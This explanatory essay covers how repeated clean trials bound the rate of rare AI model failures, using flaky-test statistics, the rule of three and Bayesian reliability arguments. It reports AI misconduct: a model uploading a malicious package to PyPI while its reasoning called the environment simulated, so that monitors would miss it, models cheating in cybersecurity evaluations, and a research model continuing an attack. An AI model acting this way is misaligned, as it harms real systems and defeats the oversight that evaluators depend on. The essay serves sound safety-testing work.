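# Repeated trials as evidence that a nondeterministic AI failure is absent

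## Intermittent failures and the question of absence

An intermittent failure appears in some runs of a system but not in others, even though the system has not changed. Software engineers deal with such failures constantly by rerunning the test, counting how often it fails, and using simple probability to judge how many passes in a row are enough. Developers of AI models have a similar problem, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, and one of them may be dangerous. If the dangerous answer does not recur when the input is repeated, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how often it can be occurring. It is much less clear whether this can also justify the claim that the model lacks the behaviour altogether.

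During a security exercise in 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The exercise was meant to run without internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. In a later assessment of this and three other incidents, Anthropic traced the upload to a single evaluation run. Other evidence of dangerous behaviour also comes from individual transcripts, including the case studies of harmful acts in simulated deployments on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

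Suppose a tester sees a model do something like this once, sends the same prompt 100 more times, and gets 100 harmless runs. The act is probably not common on that prompt, but the first run already showed that the model can do it. If the model did it one time in twenty, the chance of 100 harmless runs in a row would be about 0.6%. If it did it one time in a hundred, the chance would be more than a third, so the tester cannot rule that rate out. At one time in ten thousand, the tester should expect 100 harmless runs.

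### Why engineers rerun tests

A flaky test is a software test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues give the example of a test that shuffles a deck of cards and checks that the top card has changed. The shuffle occasionally leaves the same card on top, so the test fails even though nothing is wrong with the program.

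Flaky tests make it unsafe to conclude that a change broke a program just because a test passed before the change and failed after it. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 84% of the switches from pass to fail at Google involved a flaky test, although only about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. At that rate, a project with 1,000 tests, all of which must pass before release, could expect about 15 spurious failures each time it ran them.

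So engineers rerun the failing test. Google let its developers mark a test as flaky, and its system then reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. The test system for SAP's HANA database reruns a failing test three times, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026). Reruns change the result often enough to explain why engineers keep using them. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) examined 52,610 builds (automated rounds of compiling and testing) that developers had rerun. About two-thirds contained a job that both succeeded and failed with no change to the code. About 10,000 of those builds needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and a few needed as many as 20.

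### Why a model's answer varies

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. The drawn token is added to the text and changes the probabilities for the next draw, so one unlikely token near the start can lead to a very different answer.

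A model's answers vary by design, unlike most flaky tests, which vary because somebody overlooked something. The answers can also vary because of factors the tester doesn't control or observe, such as server load. In either case, the same request can produce different outcomes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes borderline prompts that a model refuses on one run and complies with on another.

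### Trials, rates and confidence

A trial is one run of a software test, one sampled response from a model, or one agent episode (a whole task in which the model takes many actions), scored as failure or no failure. A clean run is a trial in which the scorer did not observe the failure, though it may still have happened. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found they would have missed the PyPI upload because the reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. A tester relying on those monitors alone would have recorded an attack on real systems as a clean run.

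The failure rate, written p, is the probability that a single trial, under stated conditions, shows the failure. Testers cannot observe p directly; they see only the share of trials that showed the failure. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports two such shares from cybersecurity evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%.

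Whether a failure appears in repeated trials can depend on the conditions under which they are run. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) describes a test that starts a timer, sleeps for one second and checks that the timer is right to within ten milliseconds. The test passed all 100 runs without added load, but failed 6 of 100 when the processor and memory were under load. The code had not changed, so the 100 clean runs were good evidence only about a lightly loaded machine.

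Trials are independent if the outcome of one carries no information about another once p is known. Coin tosses are independent, but runs of a computer system often are not. *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (Lam, Winter and colleagues, 2020) describes three tests that drew on the same pool of 152 network ports. Every run marked a port as taken, and nothing ever removed the mark. The researchers ran each test alone 4,000 times, in batches of 100, with a new virtual machine for each batch. All 4,000 runs passed, but a 153rd run in any batch would have failed because no ports would have been left. Anyone who treated the 4,000 runs as independent would have put the failure rate below one in a thousand.

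The same doubt applies to models. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke off an attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic replayed the episode from that moment, for up to ten actions at a time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. The model would probably stop eventually if each decision to stop or carry on is roughly independent of the last, but it might carry on indefinitely if the decisions are strongly correlated. Anthropic did not know which was the case. Dependence makes counts of failures, as well as counts of clean runs, harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 harmful actions by models in one set of tests, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers tied them all to "a few connected behaviors".

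With independent trials, 100 clean runs give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3%, by the rule of three (divide three by the number of clean runs). The 95% is a confidence level, meaning how often the bounding procedure would be right over repeated use. It is not the probability that this particular bound is right, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 testers each run 100 trials on a system that fails 5% of the time. About 994 of them see at least one failure and so cannot report the 3% bound. About six see none and report it, and all six are wrong. Even so, the procedure errs in at most one use in twenty, as its confidence level requires.

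### Four meanings of "not reproduced"

A tester who says a failure did not reproduce may be claiming any of four things, and these claims require very different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the failure was a fluke, not the effect of a code change or regular model behavior. The practice of rerunning flaky tests developed around this claim. Lam and colleagues describe how Google and Microsoft rerun a failed test to see whether it now passes, to distinguish flaky failures from regressions (faults introduced by new code). A single pass shows that the outcome was not fixed, and it tends to come quickly. Gruber and colleagues calculated that one rerun gives 95% confidence for most flaky tests that do not depend on test order. Even so, Micco noted that developers sometimes dismiss a failure as flaky and later find that it was real. Gruber and colleagues add that the randomness may be in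 the program itself, in which case reruns hide a bug.

Calling a model's dangerous act a fluke offers almost no reassurance, because the model's answers are known to be random and the act still happened. Applying Google's three-in-a-row rule to a model would excuse such an act whenever either of the next two answers was harmless. Replays are more useful when they show that the act was not a fluke. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, so the original upload was not a fluke.

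A developer who reports no failures after a change may instead mean that the fix worked. That claim compares the test before and after the change, so its support depends on how often the test failed before. *Repeat the same test and the entire project to find flakey tests*, a tutorial on browser testing, replaces an outdated command in a flaky test, runs the test 1,000 times without a failure and remarks that it now seems "flake-free". Those runs are strong evidence of a fix if the test used to fail one time in fifty, but poor evidence if the failure was much rarer. *Repeatedly run flaky Go tests with stress*, a note on a tool that runs a test hundreds of times, uses a sample test that fails in about 0.03% of runs. Such a test would pass 1,000 runs in a row about three times in four without any fix. The note also describes debugging another test, where reruns with the tool revealed that the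 fix was incomplete.

Clean runs can directly support the claim that the failure rate lies below a stated number, provided the trials are independent and the conditions don't change. But the number worth stating may be tiny. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model which answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, produces a harmful output about once a day on average. Ordinary reruns are far too few to detect failures that rare. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that 1,000 independent reruns have less than a 10% chance of exposing a failure whose rate is one in ten thousand.

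Certifying absence means justifying the strongest claim, that the behaviour does not occur, rather than that its rate is below some number. Clean runs alone cannot justify that claim, because any number of them would be unsurprising if the failure rate were positive but low enough. In the case of the 100 clean repeats, the failure in the original run contradicts absence, unless the model or its surroundings have changed since.

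A test that passes 170 reruns may still be flaky. In their research on flaky tests, Gruber and colleagues give 170 as the number of reruns needed for 95% confidence that a passing test is not flaky. They calculated it from tests already known to be flaky, as the number of reruns that would expose the median one with 95% probability. That corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.7%, and half of the known flaky tests needed more reruns. Under the usual assumptions, 170 passes put an upper limit on a test's failure rate but don't show that it is zero.

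### Repeating one prompt, sampling many

The tester with 100 clean repeats used one prompt throughout. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Angell and colleagues distinguish breadth, the range of inputs that draw out harmful answers, from depth, the range of answers that a model gives to one input. They observe that most evaluations cover breadth but take only one or a few answers to each input.

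Repeating one prompt is no substitute for testing many prompts, or the reverse, as an invented example with two models and 1,000 prompts shows. The first model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each time it receives any of the prompts. The second always fails on one prompt and never fails on the other 999. A tester who sends each prompt once should expect one failure from either model, and so could not tell them apart. A tester who sends the second model one of the 999 harmless prompts a million times will see no failures, but will learn nothing about the prompt that fails.

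A low average failure rate does not rule out a high failure rate on a particular prompt. If the failure rate across all traffic is below one in a thousand, a prompt that makes up one ten-thousandth of the traffic can still fail every time.

Real models react this sharply to their input. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query without intending to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In Anthropic's replays of the internal research model, the rate of backing off fell from 5.5% to zero when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and rose to 100% when they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

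Safety ultimately depends on how a system behaves across its deployment distribution, the mix of inputs, settings and conditions it meets in real use. Sampling from something close to that distribution gives a fair estimate of how common a behaviour is, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) observes that the estimate becomes less precise once the behaviour is rare. Such sampling also requires the tester to know what the mix contains. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its permitted scope. Repeating its existing exercises would not have covered that case.

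## Theory: how many clean runs bound a failure rate

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt dangerously with probability p, independently on each trial. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − p. The first dangerous answer comes on trial k if the k − 1 answers before it are harmless and the kth is dangerous, which has probability (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p. This is the geometric distribution. Its mean is 1/p, so a failure with a rate of one in a hundred takes 100 trials to appear, on average.

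The average wait is a poor guide to how long to test, because waits vary so much. At a failure rate of one in a hundred, half of testers would see the failure within 69 trials, but about 5% would still not have seen it after 298.

Testers therefore work from the chance of seeing nothing at all. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate p at confidence level C, the tester needs enough runs that a system with that rate would pass them all with probability no greater than 1 − C:

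(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and C = 0.95, that is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to sets of test prompts. The table gives the number of clean runs needed for other rates.

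| Failure rate to rule out | Average wait for the first failure | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. A developer could collect three million short answers from a model, but three million hour-long agent episodes would add up to about 340 years of running time, even if many ran at once.

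### The rule of three and the exact limit

A tester often already has n clean runs and wants to know which failure rates they rule out. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the failure rate were above that limit, n clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. Since 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small, the limit is close to 3/n, which is the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the same steps give 4.6/n.

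The rule comes from medical statistics. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The 1983 article's example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent described 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction.

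By the rule of three, the new agent's risk is at most 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. An agent as dangerous as the old one would have left all 167 patients unharmed about 78% of the time. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the limit down to the old agent's risk.

Surgeons made the same mistake with keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series had reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice on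 the basis of one such study.

The rule of three slightly overestimates the upper limit on the failure rate. After 20 clean runs it gives 15%, compared with an exact limit of 13.9%, and by 100 clean runs the two agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples larger than 30.

The exact limit is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which also covers trials with some failures. If k of n trials fail, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%. In symbols, it is the value of p that solves

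Σ (from j = 0 to k) of [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05

With no failures, only the j = 0 term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, as before. One failure in 100 trials disproves a claim that the failure is absent, but it raises the upper limit on the failure rate only modestly, from 3.0% to 4.7%.

The "exact" method uses the exact binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of failures in n independent trials), but the name can mislead because the method's confidence level is only a minimum. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points this out. A 95% interval contains the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, and much more often for some failure rates. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) criticizes the method for this, because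 it makes the intervals wider than they need to be. For someone checking a dangerous behaviour, an interval that is too wide is more tolerable than one that is too narrow.

Two reports can also give different limits for the same clean runs. Many statistical packages produce a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. After n clean runs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 3.6% for 100 runs. As *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains, testers who need only an upper limit can put the whole 5% into it. For 100 runs, this gives a limit of 3.0%.

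AI researchers now use these limits. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated written descriptions into a formal language for engineering designs, using automatic checks and repeated corrections. All 604 cases ended without an error, and the researchers reported a failure rate below about 0.5%. They limited that claim to cases drawn from the same mixture of four models they had tested.

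*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems and has a section titled "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". In a part of the test where there was nothing to find, its evaluator raised no false signals on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on its false-signal rate. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate anything below 20%, so the protocol returned the verdict "safety confirmed". That verdict is correct by the protocol's own definition, but the evaluator could still raise a false signal on one component in eight, so readers need to know the tolerance as well as the count.

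### Kernel bugs with a known failure rate

An engineer who has fixed a flaky test usually knows more than the surgeons did, because the test has already failed many times. In *Is Parallel Programming Hard*, a textbook on programs that run on several processors at once, McKenney (2017) explains how long to test such a fix. McKenney works on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where many bugs appear only when two operations happen to overlap in a particular way.

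Five runs have only a 41% chance of exposing a bug that appears in 10% of runs. If the test used to fail 10% of the time, 44 clean runs give 99% confidence that the fix made some difference. For a bug that appeared in 1% of runs, McKenney gives 458 runs for the same confidence, though the formula comes to 458.2, so the engineer strictly needs 459.

A useless fix would pass all 44 runs 1% of the time, which corresponds to a confidence level of 99%. McKenney describes this as a 99% probability that the fix was a real improvement, but that probability also depends on how plausible the fix was before the runs.

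A real improvement may also be small. A fix that halved the failure rate, from 10% to 5%, would pass 44 runs about one time in ten. A fix that cut it to 1% would pass about 64% of the time. To show a large improvement, the engineer has to base the number of runs on the lower rate. In McKenney's example, a test fails in 30% of runs. Thirteen clean runs show some improvement with 99% confidence, but showing a tenfold reduction, to 3%, takes about 151.

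Some tests have no separate runs to count. A kernel stress test, for example, can run continuously for days, so the engineer records the hours without a failure. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the number expected in that time. This chance falls to 0.01 when λ = 4.6, so the test must run long enough that the old bug would have caused 4.6 failures on average.

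At three failures every ten hours, this requires 4.6 divided by 0.3, or about 15.3 clean hours. (McKenney prints 14.3, an arithmetic error.) As a shortcut, McKenney treats each hour as a single run with a 30% chance of failure, which gives 13 hours. Thirteen clean hours provide about 98% confidence, a small loss compared with the usual uncertainty about the old failure rate.

If the failure rate before a fix is known, a test that still fails afterwards can show whether the fix helped. McKenney considers a bug that occurred about once an hour before a fix and twice in the 24 hours after it. If the fix had done nothing, the probability of two or fewer failures in 24 hours would be about one in 80 million. The fix clearly helped, but the bug, or a similar one, is still there.

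*Stupid RCU Tricks*, a note on debugging the same kernel, shows that a clean run can be strong evidence that a fix helped but much weaker evidence that the bug is gone. The bug produced about one near miss an hour, so ten clean hours would be almost impossible if the fix had done nothing. But if the fix had reduced the rate tenfold, ten clean hours would happen 37% of the time. The developer therefore used a 1,000-hour run. If clean, that run would be strong evidence that the rate had fallen at least a hundredfold, but it couldn't show that the bug was gone.

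### Choosing a rate when none is known

These calculations all start from a measured failure rate. The engineer wants to reject the hypothesis that the test still fails 10% of the time, and 44 clean runs are enough to do so. A tester who wants to show that a model lacks a behaviour has no measured rate to test against.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper and Pearson's method to sampled answers and finds that the lower limit for the rate of harmful answers stays at zero when none of the samples is harmful. The interval therefore contains zero and every rate up to the upper limit.

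So the tester has to choose a rate to rule out, based not on statistics but on how often people will use the system and how much harm one failure would do. McKenney imagines a kernel bug that occurs once per century of machine time. On the more than 100 million computers that ran Linux in 2011, it would cause over 2,000 failures a day. Ruling out that rate at 95% confidence would take about 300 years of clean machine time.

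One sighting of a behaviour doesn't provide a starting rate either. If a tester sends 10,000 different prompts once each to a model that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failing on any of them, the tester should expect about one failure. The prompt that produced it has failed in its only trial, but its failure rate is no higher than the others'. If the tester repeats that prompt 299 times, there is a 97% chance that every answer will be harmless. Those repeats correctly rule out a 1% failure rate on that prompt, even though the original failure was real and the model hasn't changed.

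Even a rate measured from several trials may be too uncertain to use as McKenney does. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of ten trials, and its developer retrains it and then records 44 clean runs. The observed rate of 10% seems to match McKenney's example, but one failure in ten trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about 0.25% and 45%. If its true rate were 0.25%, the original model would have passed all 44 runs about 89% of the time. The 44 runs still support an upper limit of about 6.6% on the new model's rate, at 95% confidence, but they are much weaker evidence that the retraining worked.

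### Retesting, many behaviours and missed failures

The simple formula applies to one behaviour, one series of trials and a scorer that never misses a failure. Safety testing rarely meets all three conditions, and each unmet condition increases the number of runs needed.

Retesting after a failure can weaken the evidence most. Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in a thousand, and its developer will release it after 2,995 consecutive clean runs. The model has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt. After each failed attempt, the developer makes a change that doesn't affect the failure rate and starts again. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A report of the 2,995 clean runs may be accurate but still provide very little evidence unless it also mentions the earlier failed attempts.

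The 64% applies to a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. A model with twice that rate would have only about a 5% chance of a false pass over the same 20 attempts, so retesting mostly lets through models near the limit.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. If the developer plans for 20, each gets 0.25% instead of 5% and needs 5,989 clean runs. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs 3,688 clean runs, and each later attempt needs about 693 more than the one before.

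The same division works for several behaviours. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several limits is wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, however the behaviours are related. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this bound to combine two confidence limits on an AI agent's performance, giving each half of the permitted error. Dividing a 5% error equally among 50 dangerous behaviours gives each 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand then takes 6,905 clean runs instead of 2,995. The tester can score the same runs for all 50 behaviours if every run gives each of them a chance to appear.

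Whether a tester needs this correction depends on the claim. Suppose all 50 behaviours have a rate of exactly one in a thousand and the tester runs each one 2,995 times. On average, two or three will come out clean by luck, and a report that lists those as safe will be wrong. But if the tester makes a claim only when all 50 come out clean, 2,995 runs of each are enough, because the whole set has at most a 5% chance of passing if even one behaviour has a rate above the limit.

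When a grader (the person or program that scores each trial) misses failures, the observed failure rate is lower than the true one. If the grader catches 80% of failures, a true rate of one in a thousand is recorded as 0.8 in a thousand. The rule of three becomes 3/(0.8n), and the number of clean runs needed to bound the rate at one in a thousand rises from about 3,000 to about 3,750.

That calculation treats the 80% as known. If it comes from a check in which the grader caught 40 of 50 known failures, the true rate could be as low as 66%. If the tester splits a 5% allowance for error equally between that estimate and the clean runs, they need about 5,600 clean runs. Extra runs don't help if the grader consistently misses a certain kind of failure, as Anthropic's monitors would have missed the PyPI upload.

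### Stopping early

Testers can safely stop at the first failure, because the system has already failed the test. It is misleading to ignore that failure and continue until a long enough clean streak appears. A system that fails one time in a hundred will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows valid early stopping. The tester chooses two failure rates in advance, one low enough to accept and one high enough to reject. After each trial, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at the high rate by their probability at the low rate. The trials continue until this ratio goes above one preset limit or below another.

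Suppose a 0.1% failure rate is acceptable, a 1% rate is unacceptable, and the tester allows about a 5% chance of error in each direction. The limits on the likelihood ratio of the 1% rate to the 0.1% rate are then 19 and 1/19. Each clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 10. If no failures occur, the ratio falls below 1/19 after 326 runs and the tester accepts the system. One failure delays acceptance by about 254 runs, and the tester rejects the system if two failures occur within the first 185 runs.

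A fixed-length test with the same two rates and error limits needs 628 runs and allows up to two failures. Wald's test can therefore take about half as many runs when the system is good. It also rejects good systems less often than a requirement of 299 clean runs, which a system with an acceptable failure rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time.

If the tester sets the acceptable rate to zero, one failure ends Wald's test, and passing requires 299 clean runs, the same number as in the table for a rate of one in a hundred. Counting clean runs is thus a special case of Wald's test, and passing still rules out only the higher rate.

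### The assumptions behind the bound

The limits in this section depend on five assumptions.

1. The failure rate is constant. If it varies between independent trials, the limit still holds for the average rate over the test, because uneven rates with the same average make an all-clean result less likely. It may not hold later. Clean runs from before a model update are evidence about the old model.

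2. The trials are independent. Suppose a failure is possible only when a server is in a certain state, which occurs in one testing session out of ten, and that 10% of runs then fail. The overall failure rate is 1%. A tester who does all 2,995 runs in one session has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a rate below 0.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing AI policies that act in simulated environments, tries to secure independence by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode. This works for the sources of variation that the tester controls.

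3. The conditions in the test match those in use. Clean runs put a limit on the failure rate for the inputs, settings and machines in the test. McKenney warns that a bug may have no chance at all of occurring on the test machines, in which case more testing there will never reveal it.

4. The scorer detects every failure, or misses a known share of them. That share must hold for the failures that matter most, which may be unlike the examples that the tester used to check the scorer.

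5. The tester fixes the stopping rule before the first trial. The rule may allow early stopping, as Wald's does, but it must cover every attempt. A tester who drops a failed run as a glitch, or restarts the count after a failure, no longer has the stated confidence level.

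## Theory: what would turn a low bound into evidence of absence

Even when all five assumptions hold, clean runs only put an upper limit on the failure rate. To judge how well they support a rate of exactly zero, a tester has to compare zero with some other rate. If p is zero, n clean runs in a row are certain. If p is positive, they have probability (1 − p)^n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the runs favor zero:

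1 / (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(np)

A ratio of 1 means the runs are no evidence either way. After 3,000 clean runs, the ratio is about 20 against a rate of one in a thousand, 1.35 against one in ten thousand, and 1.03 against one in 100,000. More runs raise the ratio for any particular rate, but there is always a lower rate for which it stays close to 1.

This matters because some real failures are that rare. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data from large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. People still treat clean records as proof of safety. In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) describe a Canadian broadcast in which a speaker called the safety of a set of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody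 had ever reported a failure at the site.

### What the tester believed beforehand

To turn the likelihood ratio into a probability of absence, the tester needs a prior, which is the probability they gave to absence before the runs. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of absence after the runs are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the tester starts with even odds between p = 0 and p = 0.001. After 3,000 clean runs, the odds of absence are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the alternative is p = 0.00001, the same runs raise the probability of absence only from 50% to 51%. The table gives the results for other rates, also from even odds.

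| Alternative to p = 0 | Probability of absence after 3,000 clean runs | After 300,000 clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 51% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50.1% | 57% |

A tester rarely has just one alternative in mind. A common way to express ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The chance that the next m runs are also clean is then the average of (1 − p)^(n + m) over all rates, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n, which comes to

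(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that the next run is clean is 3,001 in 3,002, but the chance that the next million are all clean is 0.3%.

That figure depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior gives a 50% probability that the system fails more than half the time, which is far too pessimistic for most software. It also gives zero probability to any single exact rate, including p = 0, so no number of clean runs can raise the probability of absence above zero. The tester with even odds, by contrast, gave absence a 50% probability before the first trial.

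Software researchers have worked with such priors for decades. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine test results with prior assumptions about the failure rate and the distribution of inputs the program will receive, which need not be uniform.

### Ultra-reliable software

The problem became urgent when computers began controlling aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

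Littlewood and Strigini first considered what an observer could learn from a test without failures if they thought all hourly failure rates equally plausible. After t₀ failure-free hours, this observer's probability that the software will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A failure-free period of any length therefore gives only an even chance of another as long. The observer would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more.

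Littlewood and Strigini then gave the observer a more realistic prior. In this example, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for 1,000. One prior that leads to the required 50% after the test already gives the software a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test. They conclude that anyone who believes in such a system after such a short test must essentially have believed in it already.

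The conclusion is a little too strong. A clean test divides the prior probability of long-term survival by the prior probability of passing the test. The observer in the example was already about 92% sure that the software would pass, so passing changed little. Another observer, who expected the software to be either poor or superb, might have given it a 50% chance of passing the test and a 25% chance of surviving a million hours. A pass would then double the 25% to 50%. An observer can use clean runs to tell a superb system from a poor one, but not from one that is merely good enough to pass.

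A strong prior needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual sources could provide enough. Suppose a company has used the same development method for ten earlier systems, all of which met the requirement. By the uniform-prior formula, the chance that the next system also meets it is 11/12, or 92%. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. A good development record combined with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more by Littlewood and Strigini's reckoning.

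Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for the first failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten that to 114 years.

They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, joint failures should occur about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose they actually occur once in ten million hours. There is about a 92% chance that no joint failures would occur in a 100-year test, and the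 engineers might take that as confirmation that the versions fail independently, thus underestimating the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence predicted. The voting example shows the danger of moving from a low bound to absence by adding a premise that rests on the same sort of failure-free test record. Independence would justify claiming a very low failure rate, but confirming independence to the required precision takes as much testing as measuring the rate directly.

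Computing has become far cheaper since then. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could now run very extensive simulated tests. The main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software judging each result could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the other evidence about it.

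### Starting with some chance of perfection

By the 1990s there were two extreme positions on how to assess critical software, which Bertolino and Strigini call "statistical" and "perfectionist" in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (1998). The statistical camp wanted failure rates estimated from realistic testing, while the perfectionist camp wanted evidence that the software contained no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two. It starts with a modest probability that the software is perfect and makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with whatever else the assessor is willing to state.

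Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the simplest version. The assessor states only a probability P that the failure rate is exactly zero. They proved that, for predicting failure-free operation, the worst case places all the remaining probability on a single positive rate q. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

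[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The assessor uses the value of q that weakens this prediction most, which is neither high nor very low. With a high q, the failure would probably have appeared in the first n runs, and with a very low q, it probably won't appear in the next m.

With P = 0.5 and as many future runs as past ones, the worst-case chance of no future failure is 83%. With P = 0.9, it is 97%. For example, after a car's safety system has gone a year on the road without failing, its manufacturer could use this result to predict how likely the system is to go another year without failing in the same number of cars. If past runs outnumber future ones ten to one, the worst-case chance is 97% even with P = 0.5.

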